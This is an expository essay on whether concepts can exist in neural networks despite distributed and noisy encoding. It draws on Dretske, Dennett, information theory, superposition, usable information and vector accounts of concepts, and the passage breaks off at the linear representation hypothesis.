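# Concepts as information in neural networks: whether meaning survives noisy and distributed encoding

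## What it means for a network to hold a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These networks recognise images, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this well enough that people readily say a network "knows what a dog is", and so attribute a concept to it. A concept is what a thinker or system uses to group things as the same kind and to think about that kind. Someone with the concept of a dog can tell dogs from cats, expect a dog to bark, and wonder whether dogs dream.

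In most networks, no single part stands for dogs and nothing else. What the network has learned about dogs is spread across a very large number of numerical settings, each of which is also used for other things. Chance affects how the settings came about and sometimes how the network runs. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether such a network can hold a concept. Some say it can, as a pattern of information. Others say that whatever remains has lost its identity as that concept, its ability to combine with other concepts, or its meaning.

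The claim that concepts survive noisy and distributed encoding has three versions, and much of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different ones. The weakest is the information claim, that an observer who knew the network's state well enough could tell from it whether the input was a dog. The identity claim adds that something in the network, perhaps a pattern across thousands of units, is the concept of a dog, and that one can isolate it and find it again later. The meaning claim adds that this item is about dogs, so applying it to a wolf would be a mistake.

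Carrying information, being an identifiable item and being capable of error are separate properties. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several sciences use the word "representation", and two of its examples show the differences. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but only a complicated further process can extract it, so there is no obvious item to point to. A person's heart rate is easy to single out and carries information about how anxious they are, but nobody would call it mistaken if it rose because they had climbed a flight of stairs.

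### Weights and activations

To see how a network works, consider three units, where A and B each send a number to C. The connection from A has a weight of 2, and the connection from B has a weight of −1. Unit C multiplies each number by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the same two steps, a weighted sum and then an "activation function", for the networks behind today's chatbots in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

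If A is 3 and B is 1, C is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If A is 1 and B is 4, the sum is −2 and C is 0. The values of A, B and C are activations, which last only while the network processes one input. The weights, 2 and −1, are the same in both cases. Training changes the weights. An algorithm measures the network's error on an example and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If it raises the 2 to 2.1, the first input now gives 5.3, and the result also changes for almost any other input in which A is active and C responds.

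Networks are useful in large part because what they learn about one concept carries over to similar ones. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), the chapter that set the terms for most later discussion, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections from every unit that is active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further adjustments link liking onions only to the units that set chimpanzees apart.

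Hinton and colleagues write that patterns which are not active, such as the pattern for a chimpanzee while the network is processing something else, "do not exist anywhere". The weights allow the network to re-create the pattern when a suitable input arrives, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has a location of its own. A network therefore keeps a concept over time through its weights and uses it on a given occasion through its activations. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory likewise calls for distinguishing the contents stored in weights from the contents of the activations that pass through.

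*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes a model's "parametric" memory, which is in the weights and stays fixed while people use the model, from its "contextual" memory, which is the text in its current input. A user can write that a "dorrel" is a dog with three legs and then ask questions about dorrels. The model can answer sensibly for as long as the definition remains in its input, without any change to its weights. If this counts as having a concept of dorrels, the network has it only temporarily.

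### Vehicle, content and three accounts of concepts

A representation has a content, which is what it is about, and a vehicle, which is the physical state that realises it. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, apply both terms to texts and maps as well as to states inside a brain or an AI system. On a road map, the content is a road and the vehicle is ink. In an image classifier, the content might be fur or a dog's head, and the vehicle some pattern of activations. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds that influential AI papers use the word "feature" for both. One paper describes features that are connected by weights, which must be inside the network, and also neurons that recognise "dog related features", which belong to dogs. What a network represents and how it does so are different research questions,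 and may need different methods.

The distinction also shows why a concept need not be scattered or blurred just because its vehicle is scattered. Representations need not share the properties of what they represent; a photograph of a snowman, for example, is not cold. The philosopher Tim van Gelder listed the assumption that they do among the common confusions in this area in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989).

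None of this settles what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* gives three main answers.

Most cognitive scientists think concepts are mental representations, the word-sized parts from which a mind builds its thoughts. Their best argument is that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and reusable parts explain how. Daniel Dennett objects that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though they have never considered it and presumably have no stored representation of it. Likewise, a chess computer may "think" that it should bring its queen out early even though no line of its program represents that idea.

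Other philosophers take a concept to be an ability, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Michael Dummett prefers this view because he thinks that explaining understanding by inner items leads to a regress. If an inner item explained what a person understands by a word, something else would have to explain what the person understands by that item. Critics answer that the ability itself needs explaining, and that inner representations are the most likely explanation.

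The remaining account goes back to Gottlob Frege and treats concepts as abstract objects called senses, which are ways of thinking of a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man under two senses, which is why it can be news that Orwell is Blair. Christopher Peacocke argues that the same concept may have different mental representations in different people, and that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire. It is still hard to explain how a physical creature grasps an abstract object. Defenders of mental representations can also reply to Peacocke by distinguishing a type from its tokens, such as a word from its individual printings, and saying that a concept nobody has acquired is a type without tokens.

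The information claim needs none of the three accounts of concepts, since it concerns only what an observer could work out. The identity claim requires concepts to be mental representations, because only on that account could a concept be inside a network and get lost there. These representations must also be types, because each individual activation pattern is gone when the next input arrives, while the kind of pattern might survive. If concepts are abilities, a network that sorts and reasons about dogs well enough has the concept, and distributed storage is merely how it manages this. If concepts are abstract senses, noise can harm only the network's grasp of the concept, not the concept itself. The meaning claim requires a vehicle that has a content. It fits a mixed view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for, in which mental representations are sorted into types by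 the senses they express.

Giving each of the three senses of "concept" its own label would not settle the dispute, because people would still disagree about whether mental representations exist and what they explain.

Another distinction, between a concept and the information that goes with it, matters when researchers damage a network and see what is left. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves "concept" for the representation and calls the accompanying information, such as typical examples, remembered facts and rough theories, a "conception". People who believe that arthritis can occur in muscles have a faulty conception, but they are still thinking about arthritis. Similarly, a network could lose much of what it had learned about dogs and still have the concept. Research on the insides of networks often doesn't separate the two. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside*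 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information or knowledge.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

The word "distributed" has been used loosely from the start, as a small example shows. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways that neurons that are either on or off could represent coloured shapes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reviews them. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible items.

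| Code | Neurons | Active for a green square | How to recover "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | the one green-square neuron | check the four neurons for green things |
| Semi-local | 8 | the green neuron and the square neuron | read one neuron |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | A and B for green, D and E for square | read a combination of A, B and C |
| Highly distributed | 4 | an arbitrary pattern, such as on-off-on-on | look up all four green patterns |

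For the semi-distributed code, Olah gives only the pairs for green and square. For other colours, neurons B and C together could mean red, A and C blue, and all three black. No neuron is specific to one colour, but a later unit that adds A and B, subtracts C and fires when the total exceeds 1.5 will respond to green and no other colour.

If each of the sixteen items is equally likely, learning which one is present takes four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. All four codes carry the full four bits, so the information claim is equally true of each, but the identity claim can distinguish them. The semi-local code has a neuron specific to green, and the semi-distributed code has a combination of neurons specific to green. The highly distributed code generally has neither, only sixteen unrelated patterns, four of which happen to go with green objects.

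Researchers often test for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe that only weights and adds activations would find "red" in the local code without error, by adding up the neurons for red things. Olah still doubts that this code has a "red" feature. He seems right, because nothing in the code itself links a red circle to a red square, and only the probe groups them.

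The local code does offer flexibility. A later unit can easily fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With the semi-local code, a unit that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot do this. Its totals for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same number as its totals for a black triangle and a white circle, because both sums contain the same four weights. The first two totals therefore cannot both reach a threshold that the other two both fall below.

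Olah argues that the codes from local to distributed, which use fewer neurons at each step, differ in two ways rather than along a single scale. The first is composition, in which separate features such as green and square combine to represent an object. The second is superposition, in which a group of neurons represents more features than it has neurons. The semi-local code is pure composition, the highly distributed code is maximum superposition, and the semi-distributed code mixes the two.

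The more freely features can combine, the fewer of them a given set of neurons can represent. A set of *m* on-off neurons has 2^*m* possible patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, the network needs 2^*n* patterns to tell the combinations apart, so *n* can be no larger than *m*. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^*m* items. Four neurons can therefore represent either four features that combine freely or sixteen items that never occur together. If few enough features are present at once, the network can represent more than *m* of them, because it doesn't need patterns for combinations that never occur. That large language models do this is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common, but they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

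Older definitions of distributed representation combine two ideas. For Hinton and colleagues, a representation is distributed when each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) separates these ideas, using "distributed" for many neurons per concept and "superposition" for many concepts per neuron. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, thought the terms "local" and "distributed" described neural codes so poorly that the field needed better ones.

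### Many contents on one vehicle

Van Gelder's criterion for a distributed representation is that the same resources represent different contents. His dissertation says that a single point in the space of representations then functions "as a representation of many contents simultaneously". *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, follows his discussion of two looser definitions. Extending over many units is not enough, because a mental image laid out across a patch of the brain's cortex would then be distributed too. Using broadly tuned units that overlap in what they respond to is also not enough, because diagrams made of overlapping circles work on the same principle.

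Van Gelder called this superposition, using the word more broadly than Olah does. The "green" neuron in the semi-local code helps to represent both green squares and green circles, so by van Gelder's criterion those two representations partly share their resources. Olah would call this composition. LibreTexts similarly objects that the criterion also covers the old diagrams in which psychologists represented a concept as a list of shared features, which nobody considered distributed. Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees and depends on what counts as a resource.

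His definition is nonetheless the one that raises a problem for the identity claim. The claim is compatible with a large vehicle, but if the same vehicle carries the concept of a dog along with many unrelated concepts, no part of it is specific to dogs. The weights of a network normally carry concepts this way. Anyone who defends the identity claim therefore has to find the concept in something the weights do together, such as the pattern they re-create when a dog comes up, rather than in a subset of weights reserved for dogs.

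### Where chance enters

People also call networks "stochastic", meaning that chance affects them, and here again one word covers several things.

Training begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design and the same examples will usually end up with different weights. The randomness may help. Baker and colleagues mention one proposal, the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis, on which a varied start supplies many structures, some of which turn out to be useful. The randomness does not continue after training, so a network's code can be perfectly steady in use even though it is somewhat accidental, much as English speakers consistently call dogs "dogs" even though the word is an accident of history.

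A noisy unit produces different activations for the same input on different occasions, and only this is stochastic encoding in the strict sense. Some networks are noisy by design. Hinton and colleagues describe groups of randomly behaving units for which the network is provably more likely to settle on an item the better it fits a description. Brain activity also varies from moment to moment, though Baker and colleagues caution that scientists sometimes label variation as noise when it tracks something they did not measure.

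The effect of noise depends on the code. Suppose each neuron in the four-neuron code is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. The correct pattern then gets through about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), and about 2.1 of the original four bits remain. Because the sixteen items use all sixteen patterns, any error produces the correct pattern for another item. In the local code, a single error leaves either two neurons on or none. Neither pattern represents an item, so a later stage can at least detect the error.

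The randomness that chatbot users notice comes from how each token (a word or piece of a word) is picked after the model has computed the probabilities. Given the words "To be or not to", a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and "be" will probably get the highest. As Lin explains, a separate decoding policy then picks a token. It may always take the most likely one, which involves no chance, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities or some adjusted version of them. The chosen token joins the input for the next step, so one unlikely draw can change the activations that follow and send the rest of a reply in another direction. The draw doesn't change the weights or the activations that produced the probabilities. A chatbot that calls an animal a dog in one reply and a wolf in the next may therefore have been in exactly the same internal state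 just before the word was picked.

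## The view that a concept is a pattern of information, whatever carries it

A bread recipe is the same recipe in a printed book, an email or a baker's memory, even though paper, a hard drive and a brain have little in common. Some defenders of concepts in neural networks similarly think that the concept of a dog is a pattern of information. On their view, it does not matter whether one reliable neuron or ten thousand unreliable ones carry the pattern, as long as it is there.

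Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays the same across contexts. Their example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant, but the concept of a financial institution is the same in every sentence where it occurs. Under this definition, the signals that carry a concept and the work of recognising it may vary, as long as the information does not.

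This definition suits distributed and noisy codes because it doesn't refer to neurons or weights. It also allows for concepts that only machines have, since a network might group things in a way that people have no word for. But it doesn't explain what information is, or how a physical state comes to carry any. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain both.

### Information as lawful dependence

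Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed, and a ringing phone carries the information that someone has dialled its number. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, this is because each signal depends in a regular, lawful way on what it carries information about. If a man's phone rang whenever a stranger called someone else, but only by coincidence, the ringing would carry no information about the stranger's calls.

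A signal can carry information even if nobody reads it. Dretske insists on this because he wants to explain minds in terms of information, and his explanation would be circular if information existed only where a mind had already interpreted something.

A concept takes more than information. A photograph of a dog carries the information that a dog was there, but a camera has no concept of a dog. For Dretske, the difference depends on what a system discards. In *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) imagines a speedometer that shows any whole speed from 0 to 99 miles an hour. It feeds a device that plays one of four tones to indicate which gear a learner driver should use. If all hundred speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries about 6.6 bits. The third tone, which covers speeds from 25 to 49, carries only 2 bits. By discarding the difference between 32 and 43 miles an hour, the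 device puts the two speeds in the same class. Dretske calls this step digitalisation, and he thinks a system recognises nothing until it takes place.

Unlike the device, a child can learn new classes. A girl who doesn't yet know what daffodils are may have sharper eyes than her teacher, and so may already be receiving more information about the flowers. Dretske writes that she needs a change in the way she codes that information. If the lesson succeeds, she acquires the concept, which is a type of internal structure whose function is to carry the information that something is a daffodil.

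Dretske's best argument for describing such structures by their information is that no physical description would group the right cases together. Fuel gauges differ in size, shape and lighting, so an endless variety of light patterns can make a driver realise that the tank is nearly empty. These patterns may have no physical property in common, so explaining why they all lead to the same belief requires mentioning the information they share. The same argument applies inside a network, where many different patterns of activation may lead it to treat the input as a dog.

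Dretske argues that information can cause a belief, even though it may seem too abstract to cause anything. In his example, a friend has agreed to signal their arrival with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The knocks may also frighten a fly, but any equally loud noise would have done that. Only the rhythm carries the information that the friend has arrived, so if the rhythm produces the belief, it is fair to say that the information produced it. The matching question for a neural network is whether the property of the activations that carries the information "dog" also affects what the network does next.

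### Patterns in noisy data

Dretske's account covers when a state carries information. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test for whether a pattern is really there in messy data. He uses one program to print six frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars, with more random noise in some frames than in others. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. For a lightly corrupted frame, "five bars, with the following exceptions" is shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one ever thinks of that description.

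Describing the dots as bars with exceptions saves fewer bits as the noise increases. If each dot has a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong colour, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits on average. At 25 per cent it takes about 730 bits, which still saves 170 bits, minus the few needed to describe the bars. At 50 per cent it takes the full 900 bits, so the description saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

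Two frames can also have the same pattern but different noise. Someone who cares only about the bars can describe both as bars with 25 per cent noise and ignore which dots are wrong. A concept in a noisy network would need this kind of sameness, because the activations for "dog" will rarely be exactly the same twice.

Dennett writes about belief, and he looks for the pattern in what people do, whereas the philosopher Jerry Fodor expected to find it in structures in the brain. A defender of concepts in networks could follow Dennett and say that the concept of a dog is a pattern in how the network sorts, answers and predicts. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, connects the idea to learning, arguing that people build their models of the world by extracting real patterns from sensory data. Manolo Martínez and a co-author have tried to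 make the test for a real pattern more exact by basing it on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data.

### Mutual information and three small codes

Dretske and Dennett both draw on the mathematical theory of information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The measure starts from uncertainty, or entropy. If the possible states of X have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy H(X) is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them, which comes to one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X, on average:

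I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent, and it cannot exceed H(X). Three small examples show how noise and distributed encoding affect it.

Suppose a network sees dogs and wolves equally often, and one of its units can send signal A or signal B. It sends A with a probability of 0.9 for a dog and 0.2 for a wolf. A then occurs 55 per cent of the time, and dogs account for 45 of those 55 points, so A raises the probability of a dog from 0.5 to 0.82. The philosopher Brian Skyrms identifies the informational content of a signal with such changes in the probabilities. The size of the change, in bits, is

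0.818 × log₂(0.818/0.5) + 0.182 × log₂(0.182/0.5) ≈ 0.32

Signal B is rarer and carries more information, about 0.50 bits, because it raises the probability of a wolf to 0.89. The mutual information is the average over both signals, about 0.40 bits. The unit often makes mistakes, but it still carries two fifths of the information a perfect unit would. Noise therefore reduces information gradually, and removes all of it only if each signal is equally likely for a wolf and a dog.

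The next code has two units. For a dog, the network turns on exactly one of them, picked at random. For a wolf, it turns on both or neither, again at random. Each unit is on half the time whichever animal is there, so either unit alone carries zero bits. Together they carry one bit, because the two units always distinguish a dog from a wolf. A group of units can therefore carry complete information about a category even when no single unit carries any, so failing to find a "dog neuron" is no evidence that the network lacks information about dogs.

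If a combination of neurons can carry a concept, measurements of single neurons support only limited conclusions. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* reports the mutual information between individual neurons and medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, in this case hospital records. Most neurons had no special connection with any one diagnosis. The highest score was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means a neuron is linked to a single diagnosis. These results count against neurons reserved for one concept, but they cannot rule out information that only combinations of neurons carry.

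The two-unit code is also fragile. If one unit stops working, no information is left. If each unit is independently wrong one time in ten, the pair gives the right answer 82 per cent of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits.

A vote is much more robust. Suppose 101 units each indicate "dog" or "wolf", and each is right only 60 per cent of the time, whichever animal is there. A single unit carries about 0.03 bits. If the units' errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, and the result of the vote carries about 0.86 bits. If only 51 units were left, the majority would still be right about 93 per cent of the time. Distributing information across many unreliable units can thus protect it from noise, but only if their errors are sufficiently independent. If all 101 units were always wrong at the same time, the majority would be right 60 per cent of the time,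 no better than one unit.

The information a group of units carries therefore cannot be calculated by adding up what each unit carries separately. For the 101 units, the separate amounts add up to 2.9 bits, though there is only one bit to know. For the two units in the fragile code, they add up to zero.

### Whether information has to be certain

Dretske would not accept that signal A carries the information that the animal is a dog. By his definition, a signal carries this information only if the probability that the animal is a dog, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1.

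Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog and the information that it is asleep, but not the information that it is a sleeping dog, because the probability of both together may fall below 0.9. A lower threshold would also break what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy carries whatever information the original did. If each step in a chain passes on one of two answers correctly nine times in ten, the answer after ten steps is right only about 55 per cent of the time. Finally, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones does not know, without looking, that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

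The philosopher Patrick Suppes answered the point about copies in *Probability and Information*, saying that in the real world we should expect information to decay along a chain. Dretske does allow for some imperfection. He treats the stable conditions in which a signal works as fixed, so a gauge still carries information even though its spring could break. But this allowance does not cover a unit that is actually wrong four times in ten.

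Anyone who wants to apply the view to noisy networks should therefore accept, with Suppes, that information comes in degrees. The decay is less of a problem than Dretske feared, because a network can slow it greatly by taking a vote among many units at each step. Dretske's example of the bag still shows that a highly probable answer may fall short of knowledge, but one can have a concept of dogs without being certain about every dog.

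### Why the raw input is a problem

A harder problem for the view would arise even without noise. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, nothing one does to a signal can increase its mutual information with something else. If *t* is any way of processing X, then

I(*t*(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a dog as any layer of the network that processes them. If carrying that information were enough to have the concept of a dog, the camera would already have the concept, and the network could at most preserve it.

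Directly measuring the information in a network's layers does not show what the network has learned. A network with no internal noise always turns the same input into the same activations. If its activation functions always rise as their input rises, it also turns different inputs into different activations, for almost any choice of weights. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the set of possible inputs is finite, every layer of such a network carries all the information about which input the network received. If the inputs vary continuously, the amount is infinite. An untrained network with random weights would therefore carry as much information about dogs as a trained one.

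Even a narrow layer can do this, because the network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine differences between activations, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). Mutual information also stays the same under any one-to-one recoding. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018), Amjad and Geiger warn that measures with this property miss much of what matters about a learned representation. This invariance is also why all four of Thorpe's codes for coloured shapes carried four bits, even though "green" was far easier to read from some than from others.

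These difficulties mattered in a dispute about why deep networks do well on new examples. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that, during training, the layers of a small network first gained information about the input and later lost some of it. The network had 4,096 possible inputs, so identifying one takes 12 bits. To get figures that changed during training, they sorted each activation into one of 30 bins. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with small enough bins, the measured information settled at the full 12 bits.

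Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with other activation functions. They found the later loss of information with a function that levels off at both ends, but not with the widely used one that passes on only positive sums. They point out that the bins are not part of the network, and that two networks that always give the same outputs can get different scores. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen likewise found that the choice of bins can determine whether the results support the original theory. A figure for the information in a noiseless layer therefore depends on both the layer and the bins.

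Real noise inside the network makes the measure meaningful. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit, but too little to have much effect on how well the network recognised handwritten digits. A layer's information about the input then depended on how many groups of inputs it kept far enough apart that the noise did not blur them together. When this information fell during training, it was because inputs of the same class had moved closer together. This closely resembles Dretske's digitalisation, in which a system discards the differences between one daffodil and another. Noise in this case helps to show that a network has formed a class, although it had looked like a threat to concepts.

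The match with Dretske is only partial. Saxe and colleagues found that networks could do well on new examples without losing information about the input overall, although they did lose information about its irrelevant parts. In a noiseless network, two dogs with nearly the same activations can still be told apart in principle, so the network has not strictly lost any information. We can say it has stopped distinguishing them only if we assume that whatever reads the activations cannot use tiny differences.

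### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this assumption into the measure. They describe a reader by the set V of prediction methods available to it. One reader might only be able to add up weighted activations, while another could run a large neural network. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise the reader can achieve when predicting Y from X with any method in V, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

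I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the reader can use any method, but it may be much less for a limited reader. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who cannot break the code, the usable information is close to zero until someone else decrypts the message.

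Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. In the two-unit code for dogs and wolves, a reader that can only take a weighted sum of the two units does no better than guessing, so it gets zero bits. Suppose a third unit comes on exactly when the first two are both on. The sum of the first two, minus twice the third, is then 1 for every dog and 0 for every wolf. The same reader now gets the full bit, even though the first two units completely determine the third.

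This is a good answer to the problem of the raw input. Pixels carry plenty of information about dogs, but a simple reader can use very little of it until a trained network puts it into a more usable form. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise says that features in general can only make existing information more usable. The answer also fits Dretske's example of a child who had been receiving the information about daffodils all along and had to learn to recode it.

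Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is very hard to estimate from samples when a layer has many units. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error in estimating usable information, provided the reader's methods are not too complex.

### Whether the concept then depends on the reader

This answer makes the amount of information depend on who or what is reading. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". In the two-unit code, a reader that can only add can recover none of the information about dogs, although a slightly better one can recover all of it. A powerful enough reader could detect the dog from the raw pixels. If researchers are free to choose the reader, then whether the concept is present seems to depend on their choice.

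Part of this worry comes from confusing relative with subjective. Dretske had already made information relative to what the receiver knows. If a chess player has narrowed an opponent's knight down to two squares and is told it is not on one of them, she learns exactly where it is, while someone who hasn't narrowed it down learns much less from the same message. How much each of them learns is a matter of fact. Dennett says something similar about patterns. If someone converted one of his noisy frames into a string of letters and digits, people would no longer notice the bars, but the pattern would still be in the data. In the same way, it is a fact about a layer of activations that a given kind of reader can get 0.9 bits about dogs from it.

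Any choice of reader might still be arbitrary, but the least arbitrary choice is the rest of the network. Later layers have a fixed and limited ability to use what earlier layers pass on, and only what they can extract can affect the output. Whether the network has the concept then depends on the network's own abilities rather than on an outside observer.

It also means that "whatever carries it" needs a qualification. The physical carrier of a concept can vary as much as one likes, provided that whatever reads it changes to match. Suppose an engineer scrambled the activations of one layer by a reversible rule. The mutual information would not change, and anyone who knew the rule could recover everything, but the next layer would produce nonsense. If the engineer also changed the next layer to undo the scrambling, the network would work exactly as before. With this qualification, the view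 seems defensible against the problem of the raw input.

None of these measures identifies which concept a network has. Dretske pointed out that one can average amounts of information but not their contents. For example, one cannot average the news that someone's grandmother has had a stroke with the news that their daughter is getting married. Any signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Similarly, when a child learns to recognise water, the signals she receives all carry information about oxygen atoms. To show that her concept is of water, Dretske would test her on rust or air, which contain oxygen but should not prompt her to say "water". Her concept depends on what she learned to respond to, which cannot be determined by counting bits. There is a separate dispute about whether this is enough for meaning, which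 requires that she could also be mistaken.

Measures of information may also fail to show whether a concept is a "unit", as the definition by Barez and colleagues says it is. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, separates concepts from conceptions much as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does, and compares a concept to a key that unlocks a store of information about a category. People can immediately imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown because they can combine their concepts of crabs, skiing and gowns in a new thought. Mutual and usable information measure what is in the store and how easily a reader can get at it. A network could score highly on both for crabs without having any one item that it combines with others in this way.

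## The view that a concept is a direction or region in a network's activity

Many researchers think that a network reuses a single item whenever crabs come up, and that this item is a direction or region in the space of a layer's possible activations. If a layer has two units, its activations at any moment are two numbers, which one can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. The activations of a layer with 4,000 units are likewise a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Mathematicians call such a list of numbers a vector, and often picture it as an arrow to the point from the origin, where every activation is zero. This geometric view suits distributed codes, because a single direction can involve all 4,000 units.

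### Stable patterns and learned features

Hinton and colleagues held an early form of this view. In their 1986 chapter, each active unit stands for a small feature of an item, and each weight acts as a rule of thumb about which features go together. A concept is a stable pattern that breaks fewer of these rules than any slightly different pattern. If part of a description is missing or wrong, the units influence one another until the network settles into a stable pattern that fits. A region of starting points can therefore lead to the same pattern.

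A network of this kind can represent a new concept without adding a unit. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. If a new concept needed a unit that already had connections to six particular others, the chance of finding one would be about one in a million. If the concept is instead a new stable pattern of activity, the network needs only slight changes to many existing weights. These changes can be gradual, so that one pattern splits into two similar ones, as might happen when a child learns to tell wolves from dogs.

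Storing some patterns may also cause the network to settle into others that nobody stored. Hinton and colleagues accept that this leaves no sharp line between a memory and a plausible reconstruction. For the identity claim, this means that a stable pattern is not enough to show that the network learned it as a concept.

The chapter left open how a network could find good patterns by itself. Hinton took this up in a separate paper the same year. A small network learned facts about an English and an Italian family with identical family trees. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", it had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input did not show which people were alike. But each person's identity had to pass through a group of only six units. After training, one of the six mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, another tracked the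 person's generation, and another tracked their branch of the family. The network learned these features, which Hinton had not supplied, because they help to predict who is related to whom.

### Similarity, generalisation and graded membership

Psychologists reached a similar view by studying people. Roger Shepard placed items in a space so that those people judged more similar were closer together. This method recovers the colour wheel from judgements about pairs of colours alone. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that a space with many more dimensions could hold every kind of concept people have, including those they make up on the spot, such as things to save from a burning house.

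On this view, two concepts are similar if their vectors are close together or point in nearly the same direction. How close they are depends on which dimensions count and how much. Two people, for example, may be alike in height but not in weight (Otsuka 2024, *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*). Psychologists have to choose the dimensions in advance, whereas a network constructs them during training. A single dimension in a network usually has no meaning that people can name.

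Generalisation then follows because units add up weighted activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a later unit gives them weights of 1 and 2. If "dog" is the point (3, 2) and "wolf" is (3, 1.8), the unit's totals are 7 and 6.6. For "teapot", at (−1, 0), the total is −1. The unit therefore contributes almost the same for a wolf as for a dog.

On this view, membership in a concept can be a matter of degree. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and a vector model can explain this by placing "robin" closer to "bird". The members also do not need to share a feature. Otsuka recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that nothing unites all games, and says that football, Go and Tetris can belong together because each resembles other members of the same loose cluster. These effects are weaker evidence about what concepts are than they may seem, because people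 can give graded responses even when a concept has a strict definition. Piantadosi and colleagues note that people treat some even numbers as more typical than others, though every whole number is either even or not.

A vector's individual numbers matter less than its relations to other vectors, since rotating all the activations in a layer doesn't change the network's behaviour if the next layer's weights change to match. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore hold that a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation. If they are right, anyone who identifies a concept with a direction or region must define it by its position relative to other concepts and to the weights that act on it.

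Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that, with suitable operations, vectors can encode lists, logic and whole computer programs. This flexibility helps them show that nothing about human concepts rules vectors out. But if vectors can encode almost anything, then from knowing that concepts are vectors we learn little about how a given network represents dogs. Research on networks therefore relies on a more specific hypothesis.

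### Activations as sums of directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space. In the strong version, which covers all concepts, the activations for an input *x* are approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

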